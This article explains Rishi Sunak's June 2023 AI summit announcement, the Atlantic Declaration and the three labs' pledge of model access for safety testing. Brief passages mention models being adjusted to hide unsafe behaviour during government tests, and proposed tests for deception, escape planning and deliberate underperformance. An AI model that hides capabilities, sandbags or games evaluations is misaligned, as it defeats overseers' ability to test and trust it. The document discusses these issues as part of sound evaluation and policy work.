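# Rishi Sunak's June 2023 AI announcements: the Washington summit plan and the London Tech Week pledge on model access

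## Why was the British government talking about AI risk by June 2023?

On 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. On 12 June, at London Tech Week, he said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their AI models for research and safety purposes. Only ten weeks before the Washington announcement, his government had published a plan for AI that proposed no new law, no new regulator and no special rules for the kind of model those companies build.

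### Frontier models and the problem of testing them

The three companies, known in the field as frontier labs, make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. British officials in 2023 more often spoke of "foundation models", a wider term for any model that is trained on a very large amount of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. A trained model is in practice a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which the developer's software adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights can run the model, study its workings and retrain it without the developer. Everyone else has to send questions to the developer's computers and wait for answers.

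An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including whether it can help someone cause serious harm. To test for help with biological weapons, for example, a tester might put a long series of laboratory questions to a model and have specialists mark the answers. Testers have to run the model because nobody can identify such abilities just by looking at its weights, and developers cannot reliably predict them from its design. In 2023 the tester was nearly always the developer. Sunak complained that October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), that only the organisations building AI were testing its safety, and that even they did not always fully understand what their models might become capable of.

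Britain had no frontier model of its own to test; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American. Officials could have tested the public products through ordinary accounts, but those products have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal shows more about the safeguards than about what the model can do. The company can also change the model without notice, or close the account of a user who keeps asking about pathogens. And officials testing this way could discover that a model was dangerous only after its release. Some developers publish their models' weights, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the weights of their best models. To test such a model before release, or with its safeguards off, a government needs either the company's agreement or a law that compels the company to give access. Britain had no such law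 in 2023, and in March the government had explained why it did not want one yet.

### The March white paper

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March. A white paper is a policy document that usually sets out a British government's plans for legislation, but this one was largely a plan not to legislate.

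"Pro-innovation" meant that the state would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when used to summarise a long article than when used for medical advice. The approach also relied on existing regulators, each working in its own field and guided by five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people's ability to challenge a decision and have it put right). The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a duty to "have due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but would drop that plan if the voluntary version worked.

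The government argued against a new law on the grounds that early legislation would burden businesses and slow its own response to a fast-moving technology. Ministers relied on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, which had warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. They also saw no need for a new regulator, because they thought the existing ones already knew their sectors. But businesses had complained of a confusing patchwork, so the government promised a small set of central functions inside government to keep a register of AI risks, look out for new ones and check whether the scheme worked.

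The government also had a competitive motive. Donelan wrote in the foreword that Britain, having left the European Union, was free to choose an approach that would make it an "AI superpower". The EU was by then close to finishing its AI Act, a single law with binding obligations. According to City A.M.'s *How Rishi Sunak is trying to strike a balance on AI regulation*, the reasoning was that companies that found the European rules too tight would come to Britain, where the AI industry had contributed £3.7 billion to the economy in the previous year and employed more than 50,000 people. Freddie Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, doubted that this would work, because the EU market is so large that a company might find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere, and laxer British rules would then attract nobody. He also reported a worry that the existing regulators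 would lack the powers to curb AI's dangers.

Frontier models fitted this scheme badly, as the government partly acknowledged. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. Few organisations made them, and researchers disagreed about how they worked, what risks they posed and how much they could do. The UK government nonetheless judged it "premature" to take specific regulatory action. One idea it raised for later was tracking the computing power that developers use in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

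In the document's box on risk assessment, Sunak's government wrote that the central risk team would monitor "high impact but low probability" dangers, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI that could match or outdo people at essentially every task. So Verdict (2023), a technology news site, overstated the case when it wrote in June that Sunak had "initially disregarded the dangers of AI".

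### A taskforce with £100 million

The white paper also mentioned a new body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced earlier in March in an update of its foreign and defence strategy. On 24 April the government announced an initial £100 million for it. According to the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would bring together experts from government and industry, report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and follow the model of the body that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, would advise it until ministers found a chair.

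Most of the announcement was about growth. The Taskforce was to secure "sovereign" capability, meaning some British capacity in the technology, and to spread the use of foundation models through the economy. It would spend on infrastructure and public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. Safety came in mainly as a condition for adoption, since people and firms would not use systems they did not trust, although Donelan went further and called safety and reliability the greatest capability that Britain could develop. People later argued over which of these aims had been the original one. The April text shows that officials had not yet given the Taskforce the job of testing companies' frontier models for catastrophic risks.

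### Hiroshima and Downing Street

Meanwhile, public debate about AI was intensifying. In March, more than a thousand researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in AI development. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In mid-May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked American senators for regulation, and members of the European Parliament moved to amend the AI Act to add obligations for makers of large language models.

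Sunak's own language changed on the way to Japan, where the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met from 19 to 21 May. He told reporters that AI had to develop "safely and securely and with guardrails in place". Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) described the remarks as a sign of growing nerves among leaders, and The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) called them a hardening of tone. Sunak, however, said that guardrails had been "our regulatory approach" all along. His spokesman added that no country could solve the problem of AI by acting alone, a point the March plan had stressed less. Sunak suggested that Britain could bring other countries together, saying in comments that appeared in UKTN's *AI needs safety ‘guardrails’, says Rishi Sunak* (2023) that it had "a track record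 of being in a leadership position", particularly on technology regulation.

The summit produced little about catastrophe. In their communiqué, the G7 (2023) leaders told their ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", a working group that would discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by the end of the year. The topics they suggested for it included governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not extinction. The leaders also accepted that members might take different routes to trustworthy AI, which suited Britain because it had just chosen a lighter approach than its neighbours.

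At his next meeting, on the evening of 24 May, Sunak received Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Ebrahimi, 2023, *Sunak discusses rules to limit risk of AI with tech leaders*). He and the three chief executives then issued a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023). Its best-known sentence records that the four men had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". The sentence gives no view of how likely such threats are and does not promise any specific action on them.

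The rest of the text is mostly about cooperation. The four had discussed safety measures, voluntary steps that the labs were considering, and ways for countries to work together. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, which would now "advance approaches to AI safety" that could inform other countries' policies. Sunak described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. The statement does not mention access to models, although the three companies reportedly agreed that same day to the deal that Sunak announced in June. Sunak also stood by the white paper, which the statement describes as the right agile response. Within a month, though, officials were giving safety work much more prominence in their description of the Taskforce, and existential risk, previously confined to a box in a long policy document, had appeared in a statement in the prime minister's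 name.

### The extinction statement and the road to Washington

Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much blunter statement, signed by the same three chief executives. Its signatories said in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, with executives from Microsoft and Google. Leaders from Meta had not signed. Hayward counted more than 350 names, and suspected that the statement was so short because a longer one would have lost some of them.

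Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He repeated the line to broadcasters, as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted them to feel reassured. He pointed to his meeting with the chief executives and said he would raise AI with President Joe Biden in Washington the following week. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, Biden's press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, but the administration's research plan now called for work on existential risk.

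Reporters knew broadly what Sunak would ask for. Verdict, citing the Financial Times, noted that British officials had described a middle way on regulation, less "draconian" than the EU's and stricter than America's. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that he hoped to establish a global watchdog in London. *Sunak Meets with Biden*, from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, described a "grand plan" in three parts: a summit in the autumn, a watchdog resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and an international research body linked to CERN, the European physics laboratory. In Britain, warnings were also coming from the government's own advisers. Marc Warner, who runs the British company Faculty AI and sat on the government's AI Council, had welcomed the Taskforce's funding in April. By early June, according to Research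 Live's *Sunak wants Britain to lead international AI regulation*, he was saying that some artificial general intelligence systems might eventually have to be banned.

### Two readings of the shift

On one account, Sunak changed his emphasis because experts had frightened him, or at least persuaded him that he could not ignore them. This was roughly his own explanation, and Verdict likewise described a hasty reversal that followed the G7 talks and the extinction statement. The argument does not depend on the experts being right. In his October speech, Sunak granted that the worst risks were uncertain and that some specialists thought they would never happen. But he argued that a leader had a duty to take the warning seriously and act if the people building the technology warned of grave consequences.

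The other explanation is Britain's position after Brexit. Bloomberg pointed out that American and EU officials had met in Sweden in May to discuss AI rules without Britain. Hayward added that London had asked the White House for a council like the one the US and EU shared, without success. Britain was in danger of being squeezed between two larger powers, and AI safety was a subject on which it might still lead. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit* called this search for global significance after Brexit the "cynical view", though its round-up of opinion also included the view that Brexit was part of why Britain could make a good watchdog.

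Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023), a professor of economic law at Bristol, argued most forcefully for the second reading in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*. He saw an "opportunistic" attempt to reposition Britain, and suspected that a government paying for what he called a "British ChatGPT" wanted global standards that would suit its own industry. He argued that no technical breakthrough had created a new need for regulation. If ministers cared about safety, they would have started with present harms such as algorithmic discrimination, and would not have been weakening data protection in a bill then before Parliament. He also wrote that experts were united in putting the risk of extinction "close to zero". The signatures of 30 May show that they were not, but his complaint about the government's domestic record does not rest on that claim. He thought Britain would struggle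 to lead anyone on AI rules until it had revised the white paper.

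## What did Sunak announce in Washington, and what did Biden agree to?

Sunak announced the summit on Wednesday 7 June 2023, a day before he met Biden. The UK government wrote in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that the two men would talk at the White House "today", but they met on Thursday, and the American government did not put its support on record until then.

### The announcement of 7 June

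Downing Street's press release opened by saying that key countries, leading technology companies and researchers would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI" at the summit. Further down, it gave a more modest description, in which participants would "consider" the risks, including those from frontier systems, "discuss" how countries could reduce them together, and keep working on a shared approach. A meeting could do all of that without agreeing on how to test any model. Downing Street did not explain in either passage who would carry out the evaluations or how the evaluators would get access to private companies' models.

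The date and location were just as open, with the summit planned for "this autumn" somewhere in the UK. Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) noted the missing date, and some early reports assumed the summit would be in London.

The government also did not publish a guest list. Downing Street spoke of "like-minded countries" and said that invitations would go out "at the appropriate time", according to Today in the Markets' *Britain to host first global AI regulation summit in autumn*, which reported that China was likely to be excluded. When reporters asked whether this was an alliance against China and Russia, Sunak's spokesman said no. In City AM's *Sunak in DC*, he described it as an attempt to understand a fast-moving technology and find ways to deal with it "globally". A global approach is hard to reconcile with inviting only like-minded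 countries, since the press release ranked Britain third in AI, behind the United States and China. In August, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce the risks of AI, told The National (2023) that it was "great" that Britain had taken the initiative, but that a summit without China might make things worse, because Beijing could conclude that the West was trying to turn AI into a weapon against it.

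The release quoted five executives. Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the summit would play a "critical role" in bringing together government, industry, academia and civil society, though Downing Street's own list of participants did not include civil society. Amodei of Anthropic commended Sunak for convening the summit and said that an enormous amount of safety work remained. Hugh Milward, a vice-president of Microsoft UK, referred to "the kind of multi-lateral agreement the Prime Minister is proposing", although Downing Street had not said what states would be agreeing to. Marc Warner of Faculty, who had been talking that month about possible bans, said in the release only that AI needed a "human first and safe" introduction and that Britain was well placed to lead. Alex Karp of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, was included because Palantir had chosen Britain for its European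 AI headquarters, and he mentioned neither the summit nor safety.

OpenAI supplied no quotation. None of the five executives promised to let anyone outside their companies test a model, and the release contains nothing about access to models. It includes a good deal of trade promotion. Its only new commitments with numbers were for students. The government would raise the number of Marshall scholarships, which bring Americans to British universities, by a quarter to 50 a year, and fund five more Fulbright scholarships.

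### The regulator that did not appear

Press reports, including ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces*, had led readers to expect something bigger, reporting that Sunak hoped to create a global regulator and a CERN-style research centre. Fox News, relaying reports by Politico and the Financial Times, said he wanted Biden's support for Britain possibly leading an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

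Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who had advised an American AI company, was attracted to a CERN for AI because it could offer a "very controlled environment" for development. He saw the research centre and the regulator as complementary. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* quoted him as saying "you need a regulator and also ethical research backed by western governments".

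Neither body appears in the press release or in the AI passage of the joint declaration that followed, and neither leader raised them at the press conference. The Wilson Center had expected a warm reception for all three parts of Sunak's "grand plan", but only the summit was warmly received in public. Perhaps Sunak never meant to press for the other two that week, as an unnamed ally had told the Financial Times that a joint approach and international alignment came first. An inspectorate with real powers would also have needed the consent of the United States, where most of the companies it would inspect are based, and nothing American officials said in June suggests they were ready to give it.

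### What the Americans committed to

The firmest American promise is in the Atlantic Declaration, the economic partnership that the two governments announced on 8 June. In the text published by the UK government, the United States "welcomes" Sunak's plan for the summit and "commits to attend at a high level". This is a political promise rather than a treaty obligation, and "high level" could mean the president, the vice-president or a cabinet secretary. It does not commit the United States to accept any outcome of the summit.

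The Declaration also softened the aim. In the press release, participants would agree on safety measures, but in the Declaration they would be "exploring" them. The Declaration also mentions "targeted, rapid international action" at the frontier of the technology but does not specify any action. Both governments promised to "accelerate" their cooperation on AI without setting a deadline, though in the same document they gave themselves twelve months to set up a council of technology investors. Senior officials from the White House and Downing Street were to meet twice a year to advance the whole programme. The Americans added that they were working on their own comprehensive approach to AI, so they were not adopting Britain's.

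Biden was warmer in person. The transcript, The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), shows that his opening remarks listed AI with semiconductors and quantum computing but did not mention the summit. He came to it later, when a BBC reporter asked why he would not sign a full trade agreement with Britain. He said that AI had to be handled with great care and that everyone involved had to agree on the approach. For the autumn, he was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort", which he changed about a minute later to "help lead that effort". He described the job as assembling a group of nations, or perhaps a proposal (he started on one and switched to the other), and said he trusted no country more to negotiate a way through. His one concrete policy idea was to use watermarks to identify material made by AI, though he warned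 that he was overstating it.

None of this committed Biden to anything, but it was politically very valuable to Sunak, because Politico had reported in March that the Biden administration was quietly turning down repeated British requests for closer talks on AI standards. Now an American president had said on camera that he wanted Britain to take the lead. He did not say that America would follow British rules or that a regulator should be based in London, and people who later remembered the remark as an endorsement of British leadership on regulation read too much into it.

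Speaking beside Biden, Sunak gave a fairly restrained account. He said that they had "agreed to work together on AI safety, including multilaterally", and that Britain looked forward to hosting the summit later in the year. In answer to a question, he added that the two were "aligned in wanting to discuss with other countries what those guardrails should be". This was an agreement to hold a discussion, which closely matches the Declaration. He called the two countries the world's foremost democratic AI powers, but did not claim that Washington had put Britain in charge of anything. The only firm obligation he described was his own government's, to host a summit within about six months.

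### How Sunak talked about the danger

Sunak had to sound worried enough to justify a summit without sounding alarmed. His adviser Matt Clifford had made this harder on the Monday. According to Bloomberg, he told TalkTV that AI might help to create bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks that could "kill many humans" within two years. AFP's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023) reported this as a warning that AI "could wipe out humanity within two years", a much larger claim. Sunak told Sky News that he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", and again cited his talks with the companies as reassurance.

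At the press conference, Laura Barrón-López of PBS NewsHour asked how regulating AI would be any different from dealing with climate change, another existential threat that governments had been trying to tackle together for decades. Sunak treated the UN climate conferences, where countries work jointly to cut emissions, raise money and share research, as a model. He said that AI needed "that same spirit of urgency" because the technology was moving faster than people had expected. But the question implied that the climate process had gone badly, and Sunak did not explain why a similar process would do better with less time. Barrón-López also asked what the two countries were doing to protect elections from AI-generated disinformation, and he replied only with a general reference to guardrails.

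In the same answer Sunak praised an essay in which, he said, "one of your leading venture capitalists" had made the case for AI's benefits "very eloquently yesterday". He didn't name the author, but the description fits Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World", although that came out on 6 June, two days before Sunak spoke. In the manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, Andreessen told people to stop "freaking out" about AI, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.

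If Sunak meant Andreessen's essay, it was an odd one to praise there. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a summary from Andreessen's firm a16z, describes him as arguing that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced and that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI's future. Sunak was in Washington to promote a summit based on the opposite premise. He repeated only the essay's optimism, and his next sentence was about "very real risks" that leaders had to guard against.

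### Could a "mid-size country" lead?

Reporters had raised the main doubt on the flight to Washington, asking why anyone should listen to a "mid-size country" on AI regulation. Sunak bristled and said Britain was the only country apart from the United States to have brought the three leading companies together, and that it "happens to be a global leader in AI". He claimed it had more expertise and talent than almost any other country "in the western world" except America, which excluded China from the comparison. The Economist, quoted in The Week, welcomed his enthusiasm but argued that American dominance would keep drawing away capital, people and ideas, and that Britain lacked the large clusters of chips needed to train and run big models. Sunak's better evidence was the Downing Street meeting, which showed that the companies would come when he called, but not that governments would.

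The US and EU were already discussing AI without Britain. At their meeting in Sweden on 31 May, the EU's technology chief, Margrethe Vestager, said a draft voluntary code of conduct for AI could be ready within weeks (Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023)). Mujtaba Rahman of the Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, saw "something of a scramble" by Sunak to find a role in a quickly maturing debate. "I think it's going to be very hard," he said in Michigan Public's *In his 1st White House visit, Rishi Sunak talks Ukraine, AI*.

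Sunak denied that Britain was being left out, pointing to its number of companies, its investment and the quality of its research. This did not quite answer the concern that Britain would be absent when the largest markets settled their rules. The American promise to attend the summit, made a day later, was a better answer. But it gave Britain only a meeting, while the EU still had its standing council with the United States and was close to having an AI law.

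Sanchez-Graells, in the article that Inforrm republished, doubted that other countries would want what Britain was offering. Officials had pitched it as a middle way, but he thought the white paper's principles were hardly strict at all. Even the Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators that would have to apply the white paper, had criticised it. Countries that liked a principles-based approach could look to Japan, which had had one since 2019, and those that wanted binding rules would soon have the EU's. This is a strong case against exporting the white paper but a weaker one against the summit, because Sunak had not made adopting British rules a condition of attending. It is strongest against the global regulator, since a country with no AI law of its own would have had little experience to offer as host.

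Others thought that Britain's position between the two blocs made it well placed to act as an honest broker. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week, found it "hard not to cringe" at Sunak's talk of leading the way, but argued that he might be right. Outside the EU, Britain could write rules quickly, while the AI Act was two years from taking effect and lobbying made an independent American regulator unlikely. Britain also had a strong commercial law sector and Google DeepMind, whose staff regularly advised the government. Brent Hoberman, a technology entrepreneur, wrote in The Times that the government was at last showing real leadership. Olson was counting on Britain to use its ability to write rules quickly, but it had decided in March not to. Britain could still act as a broker without its own rules, but Sunak would have to persuade both blocs that its hospitality and expertise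 were worth travelling for.

A more practical complaint in June was that the world already had enough AI talks, as Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recalled in October. The Declaration supports this complaint, since it lists the OECD, the UN, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, international standards bodies and the G7 process before Sunak's summit. Chatham House thought these efforts needed coordinating but that the summit would have a distinct focus, on the most advanced systems. In June that focus was the best reason for holding the summit, because the G7 had left catastrophic risk off its agenda.

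Phoebe Li and Javier Ruiz Diaz were more concerned about who would be left out. Writing for CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, in *The Atlantic Declaration Action Plan (ADAPT)* (22 June 2023), they found the Declaration's terms vague. They welcomed its mention of "comprehensive engagement" with civil society but judged the record so far unsatisfactory, and compared it with reported efforts by the British and American governments to keep civil society groups out of the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty on AI.

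## What did the three AI companies promise at London Tech Week?

Four days after his press conference with Biden, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an annual industry conference, with a speech mostly about growth that covered the three companies' promise in one sentence. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) discussed Britain's 134 "unicorns" (start-ups valued at over a billion dollars), its visas for skilled migrants, the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank and a new HSBC bank for technology firms before he came to AI.

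### The plan and the "geographical home"

Sunak told the audience that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning about its dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all", so a country that wanted to lead on AI had to lead on safety too. His plan had three parts. The first was research at home, through the Taskforce, with £100 million and help from the frontier labs. The second was cooperation abroad, through the summit, which he again likened to the UN climate conferences. The third was the use of AI in public services, with benefits such as saving teachers hundreds of hours of lesson planning and getting NHS patients quicker diagnoses. He also included £900 million for computing and £2.5 billion for quantum technology in this third part, so the £100 million for safety was the smallest sum in the plan.

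Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation", a line that gave UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be ‘geographical home of global AI safety’* (2023) its headline. He did not propose a global regulator, though the line sounds like a call for one and the press had expected him to raise the idea in Washington. Nor did he propose any other institution besides the summit. Britain had also just declined to set up its own AI regulator, which had disappointed some in the industry, according to Silicon UK's *PM*. Martyn Warwick, the editor of a telecoms news site, was scathing in TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame*. He thought the summit would come too late, long after ChatGPT's release, and pointed out that the EU expected to have working rules in the second half of 2024.

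Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the Labour and Conservative parties, backed a more concrete idea, a "national laboratory" that would test AI and become the "brain" of an international regulator, as The National's *AI could worsen inequality Labour warns in plea to work for good* (2023) reported that day. Such a laboratory would need models to test, so the promise of access mattered more to Sunak's ambition than the slogan did.

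### "Early or priority access"

According to Sunak, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access to models" for research and for work on safety. The aim, he said, was to build better evaluations and to help "us" understand what the systems could offer and what risks they carried. This is Sunak's description of the companies' commitment, and he did not publish an agreement with it.

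The weakest part of the promise of "early or priority access" is the word "or", because a company could keep the promise with priority access alone. That might mean being served before other users of a model already on sale, or being allowed to ask it more questions. Early access is better, but Sunak did not say earlier than what. Testers who get a model six months before the public can find a danger in time for the developer to deal with it, but they probably can't if they get it the evening before.

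The word "models" is equally vague, since it could mean every new frontier model or a single old one. Sunak also didn't say whether testers would get the models' weights or only a chat window, or whether the companies would turn off their safeguards. An ordinary account with a high usage limit would have met the literal terms of the pledge.

Sunak also did not say what would happen after a test. In his account, the companies did not promise to fix what testers found, delay a release or let anyone publish the results. He gave no end date and no penalty for a company that withdrew. The arrangement has remained voluntary, and in 2026 Anthropic released a model without first giving British testers access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

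Some journalists described a firmer promise than Sunak had announced. Hersey (2023), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*, wrote within hours that the companies would share "early versions of new AI models", though Sunak had not used the words "versions" or "new". Journalists also disagreed about who would get access. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, interpreted the pledge to mean that some of the labs' work on risk would pass to British academic institutions, while others mentioned only the government.

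Ministers clarified that last point on 18 June in the UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It repeats Sunak's pledge almost word for word but names the Taskforce as the recipient. The same passage refers to "AI companies" without naming the three. Similar wording appears in a later agreement with ministers, the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, in which Google DeepMind offers "priority technical access" to its frontier models.

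### How the deal came about

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the pledge's origin, tracing it to a Downing Street meeting on 24 May between Sunak, his officials, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and some of their advisers. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He got all three executives to agree to give the government access to their latest models before release, so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers. No other country had reached such an agreement with the frontier labs.

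This does not fully match the public record, since the joint statement of 24 May does not mention access. An informal agreement could explain the omission, especially if the two sides had not yet agreed on the wording.

The dates in TIME's account are harder to explain. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak wanted to know why the three chief executives had signed what sounds like the extinction statement, which was not published until six days after the meeting. They may have signed it before publication, and Sunak may have heard about it. Or the sources, speaking long afterwards, may have combined two conversations. Neither possibility casts much doubt on the deal itself, but the account may not be reliable on exactly what anyone agreed to that day. In particular, "prerelease access" is more than Sunak announced in June. The chief executives may have agreed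 in the meeting to something firmer than their companies would put in writing, or TIME may have described the deal as it later stood.

### Weights and logs

When Sunak spoke at London Tech Week, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant. Officials had negotiated the wording with the labs but not the technical terms. They did not know whether they would get the models' weights, or whether the models would run on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets and bioweapons. The alternative was access to the models on each company's own machines, where its staff could watch the tests.

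The government asked the labs for their models' weights. The labs considered this out of the question because the weights were their most valuable asset, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft by hostile actors. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including some that were not democracies. Relations became strained. Officials then concluded that they could do their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also decided that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more than pressing them, because without the labs' goodwill they would have no models to test.

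It is hard to know how much of this was a technical judgement and how much was making the best of a refusal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued in public for something close to the outcome. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023), published on 5 July, estimated that the Taskforce could do 90% of its analysis through an API, an interface that lets outside software send questions to a model on the company's servers. He thought testers should use weights mainly when no API existed, as when a model leaked. Clark wrote on paternity leave and warned that his views might not be Anthropic's, but he was hardly neutral.

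Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Taskforce, however, told TIME that outsiders could not do some of the necessary experiments with the access they had. In early 2025 AISI still lacked the staff and equipment to examine the weights of frontier models, so they would not have helped it much. Irving said that if AISI came to need the weights, "we will ask again, more intensely". The officials were therefore probably right about the tests they could run in 2023, but they had also learned that they could not make the labs give them more access.

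The remaining problem was that company staff who could watch a government's tests could learn what the testers were looking for and adjust the model to hide the unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests on their servers and not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

Testers could still check for dangerous skills indirectly. Irving gave the example of asking a model for detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus. If the model can give it, it can do the same for a dangerous one. This is a sensible way to measure general laboratory skill, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model has learned a particular nuclear secret, which was one of the things officials had hoped to test on secure machines. Testers also have no obvious way to check for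 themselves that a company is keeping no logs.

### What the companies themselves said

The companies said very little about the pledge in June. Tech Monitor asked all three how the access would work, and only Anthropic replied. It supported Sunak's "work on research and safety" and looked forward to "collaborating with this effort and others like it", but did not mention models. Hassabis joined Sunak on stage after the speech and argued that researchers had to study AI systems to find their limits, so that governments could "put the guardrails in place". He favoured both "exceptional care" and optimism. Altman was in Tokyo, where, according to Silicon UK, he told students that he had begun his world tour sceptical about quick global cooperation on existential risk and was ending it "quite optimistic".

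In October, Google DeepMind (2023) gave a more specific description in its reply to the technology secretary, who had asked about its safety practices. It listed "structured model access for selected researchers" as part of its work with the Taskforce. The phrase is narrower than anything Sunak had said at the conference, and it leaves a good deal of control to whoever selects the researchers and structures the access. The company also wrote that it was giving outsiders structured access to a single model, which it described as "one of our leading models".

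Clark's top priority for the Taskforce was the ability to put any question to any frontier model, without which he thought it would achieve nothing useful. He imagined the government letting a company release a model only if government experts first tested it for some particular misuse. Nobody had offered to accept such a condition in June. He also wanted tests for misaligned behaviour such as deception. In one, testers would ask a model how it might break out of the closed environment it runs in, and look for signs that it was deliberately giving poor answers.

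Clark thought 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers and researchers, could do the work, provided the government accepted how hard evaluation was. In hundreds of conversations, he had met policymakers who assumed that good tests for bias or biological risk already existed. "Reality is 'worse than they think'", he wrote. If he was right, the Taskforce would need more than access to the models, because it would have to invent many of the tests it meant to run.

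### Was it the most money for AI safety?

Sunak said the £100 million meant Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He gave no figures for other governments, and in April his government had presented the money mainly as a boost for growth and public services. The press accepted that earlier account. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described the aim as "sovereignty and competitiveness".

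To reach his total, Sunak had to count the whole fund as safety money, including whatever went on infrastructure and pilots in public services. He could cite Donelan's statement in the UK government's April announcement that safe and reliable systems were "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". But making a chatbot reliable enough for a hospital is different work from finding out whether a frontier model could help a terrorist. That autumn, ministers still told the UK Parliament that the fund was to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

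The comparison looks better in hindsight. AISI had £100 million in public funding, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. But in June 2023 neither institute existed, and Sunak was describing a funding decision his government had not finished making.

The appointment of Ian Hogarth on 18 June was better evidence that the Taskforce's purpose was changing. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government said that safety research would be "a key focus" for the Taskforce in the months before the summit, and that he would have the same sort of delegated authority as the head of the Covid vaccine body. Hogarth said that safety had been short of resources while AI's capabilities advanced quickly. Chloe Smith,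 then technology secretary, still talked about delivering growth.

Hogarth was an investor in the field, so he agreed to terms that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Ministers promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work changed.

### Reactions to the speech

The UK government's press release, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), included praise that Downing Street had arranged in advance. Zahra Bahrololoumi of Salesforce said this was "a watershed moment for our industry", and Joanna Shields of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company, welcomed the Taskforce and the summit as a solid foundation. Vishal Marria of Quantexa, a data company, liked the "pro-innovation" approach but also called regulation "much-needed". None of them was reacting to the access pledge, which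 Downing Street left out of the release. The release also quoted Hassabis, but he said only that he looked forward to his conversation with Sunak.

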